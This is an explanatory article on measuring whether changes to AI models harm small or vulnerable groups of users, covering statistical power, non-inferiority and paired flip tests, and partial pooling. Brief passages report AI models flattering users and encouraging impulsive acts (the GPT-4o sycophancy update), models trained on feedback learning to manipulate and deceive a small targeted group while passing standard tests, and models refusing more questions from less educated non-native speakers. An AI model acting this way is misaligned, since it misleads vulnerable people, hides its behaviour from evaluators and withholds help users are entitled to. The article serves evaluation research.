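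Users often volunteer some of this information, so Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether including it in the prompt would close the gap. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, ordered either by how relevant professionals considered them to safety or by how likely users said they were to share them. The order made no significant difference, perhaps because the two top-five lists largely overlapped. With more context, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but they remained about a point below the scores from a judge without the profile. Adding background to test prompts is therefore useful, but the judge still needs the full profile.

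Personal information can also make answers worse. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before factual multiple-choice questions. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or weak English, and the drop was largest when it described both. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. These models are old, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography, so the figures may not apply to current products. But the method is easy to repeat on any new version, because only the description of the user changes.

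Users who type the same prompt may get different answers because chat products draw on stored memories and past activity. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those from repeated API calls, which carry no history. Answers in users' accounts varied more for all nine prompts that asked for recommendations. When asked to recommend companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API and 35% of answers in users' accounts.

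Personalization may not explain the whole difference, since chat products also give the model standing instructions that a bare API call lacks. Greater variety also doesn't mean that any group got worse recommendations. Tests with simulated users give a more direct sign of possible harm. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash invented profiles or samples of old conversations, it consistently scored lower on 514 MMLU questions than in any run without them. A developer who tests only through an API without user history would miss this kind of drop.

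### When users like the answers that harm them

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled the update back within days.

The tests before the release had given little warning. OpenAI said that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old, seemed to show that people liked the model. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the A/B tests measured engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a small set of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over these testers.

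OpenAI believes the update's training changes, including greater use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, part of which appears in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Breaking the ratings down by type of user might not have revealed the problem either. Someone who is about to stop taking medication on impulse may give a high rating to a model that calls the plan brave. If the people at greatest risk give the highest ratings, the breakdown will show a benefit for the group being harmed. The developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on immediate approval, such as a clinician's assessment of the answer or a survey of the same users weeks later.

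Training on feedback can also produce a model that treats only a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, and an evaluator who never imitates those users would have little chance of finding it. Because the users were simulated, it isn't clear how easily this would happen in a commercial product.

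OpenAI's figures give some idea of how many users may be vulnerable. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

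The shares of messages were smaller, at 0.05% for signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about one that suggested psychosis or mania, whereas 10,000 weekly users would include about seven people showing such signs. These figures measure apparent distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change them considerably. They are still a strong reason to separately test changes in tone or agreeableness on conversations of this kind.

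### Heavy users and the long tail

Harm can also fall on the people who use a product most. For example, in a July 29, 2026 post about quotas, Thibault Sottiaux admitted that OpenAI had overlooked the long tail of GPT-5.6 Sol usage. Some subscribers had used up their allowances much faster than OpenAI had expected. Xu and Wu cite this admission in a discussion of benchmark scores, which makes it sound as if it were about the quality of answers.

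OpenAI had been trying to reduce consumption for weeks. In a July 12 post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced changes to make Sol more efficient and temporarily removed a five-hour usage limit from several paid plans. A day later, Android Authority (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive said optimizations had given users 10% more usage.

On the same day as the remark about the long tail, the company published *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which reports that Sol outperformed Claude Fable 5 on a coding index at less than half the cost. This doesn't contradict Sottiaux, because the index covers a fixed set of tasks and a subscriber's own work may be very different.

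In Xu and Wu's token counts, the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the type of work. On graduate-level knowledge questions, Sol used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 at both the median and the 95th percentile. On IFBench, its mean token use was 36% higher. Across all 900 test items, the mean was only about 6% higher, so a customer whose work resembled IFBench and who relied on the overall figure would have badly underestimated the increase.

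The effect on one heavy user could be even larger. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, Schmalbach compared logs from two 14-day periods, covering 1,667 coding sessions on GPT-5.5 and 1,715 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Average use rose from 7.3 million to 16.45 million tokens per session. The sessions involved different work, which might account for part of the rise.

Few users run about 120 sessions a day, but a company can't ignore those who do when they account for much of its costs. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude in July 2025, it estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers (Willison, 2025). One of those subscribers had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan. Median usage would stay the same even if everyone in the top 5% started using ten times as many tokens.

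### Choosing groups of users

The best way to choose which users to test is to look at how the intervention works. A developer that compresses a model using mostly English calibration text should compare results across languages, and one that changes routing should compare platforms and conversation lengths. A limit on answer length might hurt beginners who need the explanations it removes. If the developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, people who come for reassurance are an obvious group to examine. The developer should write down the groups and the expected harms before seeing any results.

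Companies already record many useful traits, including language, platform, subscription plan, conversation length and volume of use. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline to compare how three groups use Codex: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own workers. A company could compare complaints or failure rates in the same way. They also found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while adoption elsewhere is lower and uneven. A trial among staff is therefore a poor test of how a change affects people who are new to the tool.

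Harm related to users' health, disability or education is harder to check for, because a company usually doesn't know these things about its users and often shouldn't try to find out. Inferring from someone's messages that they are suicidal or struggle to read would create a sensitive record that could leak or be misused. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. In 2025, these limits protected users' privacy but made some bugs harder to reproduce.

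Publishing only totals protects users' privacy better, but systems that do this often suppress counts for very small groups, which may be the ones at risk. Measuring repeated failures also requires linking one person's requests over time. A random identifier that expires after a few weeks would be enough for most such studies, and it needn't reveal who the person is.

Developers can learn about sensitive traits from volunteers. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, who knew they were taking part in a study. But volunteers may differ from other users, and few people in a severe crisis are likely to sign up for a survey.

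Invented profiles can cover those cases without exposing anyone, but they may be unrealistic. When Wang and colleagues gave models written profiles of users, the recommendations tended to be even more varied than those in real accounts. A developer should therefore check its simulated users against at least a small group of consenting real users before relying on the size of any effect.

### What complaints can and cannot show

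A complaint can prove that a fault exists without any statistics, as when a user sends a screenshot of a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. Complaints can also help date a fault. Reports of poor answers from Claude spiked on August 29, 2025, the day of the load balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. A log of every change, with its date and the platforms it reached, would make such coincidences easier to spot.

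Complaints are much less useful for estimating how many people a fault affects. In *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum in August 2026, one customer reported getting about a tenth of the previous month's usage. Another worked "really hard" and still couldn't use up the quota in half a week. A third pointed to a separate thread with 431 messages from about 150 users. OpenAI had announced 6 million active users in July, so 150 is about 0.0025% of them. That percentage doesn't show how common the problem was, because many affected customers would never have posted, and some who did may have been doing harder work than before.

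A company also should not dismiss complaints because they conflict. Sticky routing at Anthropic made a real fault affect some users much more than others, which led to conflicting reports. Such reports are also likely if only people's workloads have changed, so the next step is to look for a comparison that can distinguish between the explanations.

Sometimes a complaint suggests a check. In *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a customer relays Sottiaux's explanation that the limits hadn't changed and that Sol used more tools. But the customer also says that tasks on the older GPT-5.5 now take 9–12% of the five-hour limit, up from 4–5%. Sol's use of tools can't explain that. OpenAI could rerun a few saved tasks on GPT-5.5 and check the tokens used and the share of the allowance charged against the old records. If the tokens are the same but the charge has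 doubled, the fault is in the accounting rather than the model.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a change is safe. People who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery had no reason to object to it, and someone who reads only Korean is unlikely to post on an English-language forum. A patient who gets a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may never find out it was wrong.

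## How much data it takes to see harm in a small group

Ratings from a randomized comparison can reveal harm that nobody complains about, but only if enough of them come from the affected group. The number needed depends on the size of the loss, the noise in the ratings and how sure the developer wants to be of detecting the loss. It also depends heavily on whether the developer analyzes the group separately or looks only at the overall score.

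### What determines power

Suppose a developer randomly assigns requests to an old and a new version of a model, and some users respond with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each version's requests make up one arm of the test. Even if the versions are equally good, their thumbs-up rates will differ a little by chance, and the standard error measures how large these differences usually are. In a two-sided 5% test, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which happens 5% of the time when the versions are equally good.

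If the true loss equals 1.96 standard errors, the test's power, or probability of detecting the loss, is only about 50%, because the estimate is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it. To have 80% power, a common target, the true loss must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. For thumbs-up rates p₁ and p₂, this gives the number of ratings needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

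Because the difference is squared, detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many ratings.

### A ten-point loss in poetry

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the poems they rate, and a new version lowers that to 60%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 poetry ratings per arm. With only 100 per arm, the test would miss the drop about two times in three.

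If poems account for 1% of all ratings, the developer needs about 35,000 ratings per arm to get 350 for poetry. A large service could collect that many, but the developer would also have to calculate the rate for poetry separately. If poetry is the only task that changed, the overall rate falls from 70% to 69.9%, and detecting that fall takes about 3.3 million ratings per arm.

The same arithmetic works for any group. If a group supplies a share s of the ratings and its score falls by d, the overall score falls by s × d. The total number of ratings needed is then proportional to:

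- 1 / (s × d²) if the developer examines the group separately
- 1 / (s² × d²) if the developer examines only the overall score

The second number is 1/s times the first, so for a group with 1% of the traffic, relying on the overall score takes about 100 times as much data. (The ratio in the poetry example is about 93, because ratings are slightly noisier at 60% than at 70%.)

In the Gemini experiment by Dathathri and colleagues, each arm had about 10 million responses. Assume again, purely for illustration, that users rated 1% of them, and that 70% of the ratings were positive. The test would then have had these limits:

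| Group's share of ratings | Ratings per arm | 95% interval extends each way by | Smallest loss detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.1% | 100 | 13 points | 19 points |

Under these assumptions, analyzing poetry separately would almost certainly reveal a ten-point fall. The overall rate would show a significant change only about 8% of the time, hardly more often than if there had been no fall.

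### Why "not significant" does not mean "no loss"

In a test with 100 poetry ratings per arm, the new version might score 4 points lower, with a 95% interval from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 9. That drop is not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a severe one.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin, the largest loss worth tolerating, and then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much unless the data rule it out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which describes such a test for comparing predictive models, bases the decision on the lower confidence bound. With a 2-point margin, the new version passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above −2:

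| Change in thumbs-up rate (95% interval) | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (−1.5 to +0.9) | No significant change | Passes |
| −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | Significant loss | Passes, because the loss is smaller than the margin |
| −1.0 (−5.0 to +3.0) | No significant change | Fails, because the loss could be as large as 5 points |
| −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.5) | Significant loss | Fails, because the loss exceeds the margin |

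*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, provides an example of the combination in the second row. It compares how well 12 models do in the two languages. In paired tests, four models had significant differences, but the differences were at most 4.8 points. All 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. An equivalence test works like a non-inferiority test but limits gains as well as losses.

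The combination in the third row is easy to overlook, even in a careful study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used an AI judge to rate answers from compressed and original models on a seven-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.3 points. Over 220 prompts, storing Qwen2.5-7B in 4 bits changed the mean by +0.01 points (−0.10 to +0.12), which is strong evidence of equivalence. Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit version was indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in every domain. But the estimate for Chinese prose was −0.16 (−0.42 to +0.10), and the paper's own table lists Chinese and the hardest problems as undetermined. The study had only 40 Chinese prompts, and showing equivalence with 80% power would have taken about 70, even if compression did no harm there.

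The number of ratings needed for a non-inferiority test comes from the same formula, with the margin in place of the loss. If both versions have a true thumbs-up rate of 70%, a 2-point margin requires 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0004, or about 8,200 ratings per arm, in each group the claim covers. Collecting that many poetry ratings from ordinary traffic would take about 820,000 total ratings per arm. If the new version is actually 1 point worse, the requirement rises to about 33,000 poetry ratings per arm, because the estimate will usually land closer to the margin.

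Showing that every group is safe takes even more data. With five groups and 80% power in each, a harmless change would pass all five tests only about a third of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all five, each group needs about 14,000 ratings per arm.

### Who should set the margin

The margin can decide the result, and a developer eager to release a new version has a reason to make it wide. People who use the model for a task can better judge how much loss matters. Working poets could compare pairs of poems that differ by known amounts and say how large a difference would make them stop using the model, and clinicians could do the same for medical answers. The developer should explain what the change would save or improve, since users might accept slightly worse answers at half the price. When lives may be at stake, an outside reviewer should approve the margin.

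Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, the researchers added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after inspecting the main outcomes. All five intervals fell within it. They call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

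Kaplan set the 0.3-point margin in advance, partly because it matched the resolution of a pilot study and partly because it was smaller than any effect the AI judge had flagged as noticeable. That is a reasonable start for a measurement method, but a loss too small for the judge to flag could still matter to a reader. A developer should also not choose a wide margin just because a narrower one would cost too much to test. If it can afford only enough ratings to rule out a 6-point loss, it should say so and leave open whether there is a 2-point loss.

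Each group needs its own margin. If poetry is 1% of ratings and every poem got a thumbs-down, the overall rate would fall by only 0.7 points, so the new version would pass a test that allows a 2-point drop in the average. Small losses can also add up over successive releases. Given enough data, five updates that each lower poetry's rate by 1.5 points could all pass a 2-point test for poetry and leave it 7.5 points worse. Comparing each release with a fixed older version, as well as with the one before it, would catch this.

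### Counting the answers that changed

When both versions of a model answer the same questions, a developer can learn more by comparing their answers question by question than by comparing their overall scores. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

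Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the new version is just as accurate as the old one, each changed answer is equally likely to have gone either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value of the exact one-sided test is the probability of getting at least b heads. If this probability is below 5%, the result counts as evidence that the model got worse.

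Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both versions. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, accuracy is about 50% and 10% of answers flip. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, so the analysis would need five times as many questions for the same precision.

Their formula for the approximate power of the test is:

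power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − d × √(N / f))

Here N is the number of questions, d is the true fall in accuracy, f is the share of answers that flip, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a given fall in accuracy, more flips reduce power because flips that cancel out add noise.

Kübler and colleagues report that their approach can identify even a 0.3% fall in accuracy as real. In their example, Llama-3.3-70B ran with part of its working memory stored in 8 bits. On 20,282 questions, 453 answers went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, a net loss of 58 answers, or 0.29 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a net loss at least this large about 2.5% of the time.

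The observed fall was 0.3 points, but the test wouldn't reliably detect a true fall of that size. With the same number of questions and the same flip rate, it would detect one about 67% of the time. Raising that power to 80% would take about 29,000 questions.

The test is far less sensitive in a small group. At the same flip rate, a set of 200 questions would produce about eight flips, and the result would be significant only if at least seven were losses. Seven losses and one gain are a net fall of 3 points, ten times the fall that was significant in the full set.

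Pooling all the questions can also hide a loss of accuracy on one benchmark. Kübler and colleagues therefore propose two further tests. One combines the separate results for each benchmark, and the other checks whether the worst result is more extreme than chance would explain. When they stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 8 bits, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled test found no significant change (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The test of the worst benchmark gave p = 0.014 after correcting for the six benchmarks. This result could still be due to chance, because the study made 17 such comparisons between models.

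### Whether flips alone show damage

Kübler and colleagues developed their test partly in response to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "flips" for compressed models. Dutta and colleagues found that common compression methods changed accuracy by no more than about 2% but flipped up to 13.6% of answers. They argue that because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, developers should measure how much it differs from the original as well as how accurate it is. They also found that models with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4.

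Their data suggest why gains and losses so often balance. Compression mostly changes answers the model was unsure about, which are more often wrong to begin with. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 13.2% of the original model's wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Some of the wrong answers became right, so many of the gains may be due to chance.

Kübler and colleagues object that an unmodified model's answers also flip. When they ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers flipped, and changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Such changes can affect answers because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result. Flip rates also failed to show which compressed models had lost accuracy. Two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but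 the first was as accurate as the original and the second was 0.79 points less accurate.

Later work supports this objection. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model, using a standard measure of how far a model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, this distance correlated at 0.94 with the number of flips but at 0.00 with the overall score. It predicted how many answers changed, but not whether they got better or worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026), which studied 802 altered copies of 19 models, also cautions that such statistics describe changed decisions, not benchmark quality.

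A high flip rate doesn't show that a model has become worse overall, although the losses may still be concentrated in one task. Dutta and colleagues are also right that any change in answers matters to some customers, such as a company whose software depends on getting the same answer as before. A developer that finds many flips should sort the losses and gains by task and run the paired test on each task.

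*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that accounts for harmless changes in answers by reporting only the flips beyond those caused by restarts, different serving software and changes in request batching. Measuring an excess takes a moderate amount of data. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that if 5% of answers flip on a rerun, detecting a rise to 10% with 80% power takes about 185 items, and detecting a rise to 8% takes 477.

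### Comparing two groups

A significant loss on one task and a nonsignificant loss on another don't show that an intervention hurt the first task more. Suppose that, with 350 ratings per arm for each task, poetry falls by 10 points and argument by 5. Only the loss in poetry is significant, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two losses runs from about −5 to +15 points, so the true loss in argument may be just as large.

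The difference is hard to estimate because it combines the noise from both groups. Statisticians call a difference between two groups' effects an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman compares its standard error with that of the average effect. With N people split equally between two groups and two arms, and with equally noisy outcomes (standard deviation σ), the standard errors are:

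- 2σ/√N for the average effect over both groups
- 4σ/√N for the difference between the groups' effects

Because the standard error is twice as large, detecting an interaction the size of the average effect takes 4 times as much data. If the interaction is half that size, the data needed quadruples again, to 16 times as much. A study with 80% power for the average effect would have about 10% power for the half-size interaction. If it did find a significant interaction, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true value.

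The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Gelman gives other cases in a follow-up post (2023):

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Difference | Data needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* similarly emphasizes that the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape, for example whether the effect weakens in one group or reverses. If an intervention lowers poetry scores by 10 points and raises coding scores by 10, and the groups are the same size, the average effect is zero but the two effects differ by 20 points. The interaction is then much easier to detect than the average effect.

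Gelman's factors compare the interaction with an average over both groups. Finding a 10-point difference between poetry and argument takes about 700 ratings per arm in each group, roughly twice as many as measuring the loss in poetry alone. Finding a 5-point difference takes about 2,800. Comparing poetry with all other traffic takes almost no more poetry ratings than measuring the loss in poetry alone, because a group with 99% of the ratings contributes very little noise.

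A developer who only needs to know whether poetry is safe can therefore skip the comparison and test poetry against its own margin. The comparison matters when the developer is deciding what to do next, such as whether to turn off a watermark only for poems.

### Getting more from the same budget

The most effective remedy is to oversample small groups. Take the earlier example of a service with five kinds of traffic, of which poetry is 1%. With 41,000 ratings per arm, the developer could either sample at random or collect 8,200 for each task:

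| | Random sample | Equal numbers for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry ratings per arm | 410 | 8,200 |
| 95% interval for poetry extends each way by | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 95% interval for the overall average extends each way by | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

To calculate the overall average from the second sample, the developer must weight each task by its share of traffic, or poetry would count twenty times too much. The second sample makes the average slightly less precise but the estimate for poetry much more precise. In a live test, the developer could ask for a rating more often after a poem. It should use the same rule in both arms and identify poems from the request, since the intervention could change the answer.

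Software that sorts requests by task has to be very accurate when a task is rare. If about 1% of requests are for poems, and the software finds all of them but also labels 1% of other requests as poetry, about half of the "poetry" group won't be poetry. A 10-point loss will then look like 5 points, and detecting it will take about 1,400 ratings per arm instead of 350.

Outside live traffic, the developer can give both versions the same prompts. If their poems get different ratings 20% of the time, about 160 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%, whereas separate prompts would require 350 ratings per arm. Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. When they ran an unmodified model ten times on MMLU-Pro, it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the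 flips that two compressed versions later produced. But an intervention might make the model fail questions it used to get right every time, so the developer should keep some easy questions in each group.

Running each prompt several times reduces the noise from sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions needed for a paired comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / d²

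In this formula, ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from question to question, σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each version's score varies between runs of the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even infinitely many runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because more runs can't make up for having too few questions.

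A more consistent judge may help even less. In Kaplan's study, two ratings of the same answer typically differed by about 0.4 points, while the ratings of two fresh answers to the same prompt differed by 0.9. The judge accounted for only 8% of the variance in the paired comparisons.

Finally, the analysis has to account for ratings that aren't independent. Suppose each user stays on one version and 350 poetry ratings come from 35 people who rated ten poems each. Some people are generous and others rarely like anything, so ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between two ratings from the same person is 0.3, the standard adjustment divides the number of ratings by 1 + 9 × 0.3, so the 350 carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. The developer would learn much more from one rating from each of 350 people.

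Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating users, rather than individual ratings, as independent. The same correction applies to questions that share a source. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Software such as the Python library in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can calculate clustered errors, paired tests and power, but the developer must still specify which results belong together.

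The GPQA result for the 8-bit Llama model, 17 losses and 4 gains, came from 1,192 items. GPQA's three published versions contain 546, 448 and 198 questions, which add up to exactly 1,192, and each smaller version is a subset of the larger ones. Many questions were therefore probably in the test two or three times, so the 21 losses and gains may represent far fewer than 21 separate questions.

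## Estimating how the effect varies across tasks and users

When a group has too few ratings to measure its loss precisely, a developer can sometimes make up for this by assuming, for example, that an intervention affects similar tasks in similar ways. The main methods for estimating group effects differ in how much they assume, and a wrong assumption can hide the loss the developer is looking for.

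### Defining the group effect

For each request i, let Yᵢ(0) be the quality of the old version's answer and Yᵢ(1) the quality of the new version's. The difference between them is the individual effect, and the group effect is its average over all the requests in a group g:

group effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g]

*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) defines the conditional average effect in the same way, as the average effect among people with given characteristics. A group can be as broad as all poetry requests or as narrow as Korean-language requests for rhymed poems. It must be defined by the request or the user, not the answer, because the intervention could change the answer.

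### Separate means and regression

The simplest method is to subtract the old version's mean score from the new version's within each group. It requires only that the developer assigned versions at random or gave both versions the same prompts, and it gives an estimate and an interval for each group. Allcott's study of energy reports, described in *Bit by Bit*, had enough data to do this for each tenth of its households because each tenth contained about 60,000 homes.

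When a group is small, a mean calculated separately for it is too noisy to use. For example, SQL, a database query language, accounts for only 0.6% of prompts on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable ranking of models for SQL takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and therefore around a million votes in total.

A regression with interactions can get more out of small groups. Suppose a developer wants to know how a new version affects Korean requests and poetry. It could fit this equation, in which "new", "Korean" and "poetry" are each 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't:

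score = a + b × new + c × Korean + d × poetry + e × (new × Korean) + f × (new × poetry)

The new version changes the score by b for English prose, b + e for Korean prose, b + f for English poetry and b + e + f for Korean poetry. If b is 0, e is −3 and f is −4, the estimated loss for Korean poetry is 7 points, even if the data contain very few Korean poems. But this assumes that the two losses add up. If the new version ruins rhyme only in Korean, the true loss might be 20 points, and the equation cannot represent that. Adding a term for new × Korean × poetry would allow it to, but each of the four groups would then have its own unrestricted effect, and the estimates would again be as noisy as separate group means.

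The results also depend on which traits the analyst includes. Costa and Kahn published two estimates of the energy reports' effect for each ideological group because the estimate changed depending on which other variables the regression included.

When answers are either right or wrong, analysts often use logistic regression, which estimates effects on the log-odds of a correct answer. As Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, the same effect in log-odds can mean very different changes in percentage points. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds lowers accuracy from 50% to 38% on one task, but from 95% to 92% on another. An analyst could truthfully report that the intervention affected both tasks equally, although users of the first would see four times as many additional errors.

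Logistic regression can also fail on repeated runs of a language model. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the runs were either all correct or all incorrect in 81.9% of the combinations of task and test condition. The best-fitting log-odds for these combinations are infinite, so the researchers used a linear model of the probability instead. A linear model always gives an estimate, but it can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%.

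### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates many group effects together and pulls each one towards their common mean. The noisier a group's own result, the harder the pull:

pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × common mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. The method assumes that the groups are similar enough for data from the others to inform the estimate for this one. It usually also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve.

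Suppose poetry scores 10 points lower with the new version, with a standard error of 4, and true effects across tasks are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Then w = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The 95% interval changes from [−17.8, −2.2] to [−5.5, 1.5], so the estimated loss is much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

This is prudent if poetry is one of 50 tasks that the developer measured with the same low precision, and it stood out only because it had the lowest estimate. With these numbers, the lowest of 50 estimates would typically be about −10, and tasks with such estimates would have a true loss of 2 points on average. A developer that treated the −10 as the true loss would spend weeks fixing a problem that was mostly noise.

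But if the intervention lowers the poetry score by 10 points and does nothing to the other 49 tasks, the common mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation of the true effects is 1.4, so the formula gives poetry's own result a weight of only 11%. The estimated loss for poetry would then average 1.3 points instead of 10. The formula shrinks it this much because it assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, under which a task 7 standard deviations from the mean should almost never occur. Yet a watermark that damages only rhyme would produce exactly this pattern of one large loss among many unchanged tasks.

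The result also depends heavily on τ, which is difficult to estimate from a handful of groups. For the same poetry result and a common mean of zero:

| Standard deviation of true effects (τ) | Weight on poetry's own result | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | −0.6 | −2.5 to +1.3 |
| 2 | 20% | −2 | −5.5 to +1.5 |
| 4 | 50% | −5 | −10.5 to +0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | −8 | −15.0 to −1.0 |

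With few groups, the analyst's prior (the assumption about τ made before seeing the data) can decide which row applies. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute built *HiBayES*, a software package for partial pooling of evaluation results. In their first example, the prior puts the standard deviation between domains mostly below 0.2 in log-odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers were enough to outweigh this prior, and the pooled estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. But if a domain had only 20 answers, about half of them correct, and τ were 0.1, the domain's own result would get a weight of about 5%.

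Luettgau and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. On DS-1000, which has data science problems, the pooled intervals were 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, they were 75–78% for Claude and 80–83% for GPT-4o. Ordinary t-tests showed the same two differences. This is unsurprising, because pooling matters most when data are scarce, and even the smallest of the four benchmarks had 257 questions.

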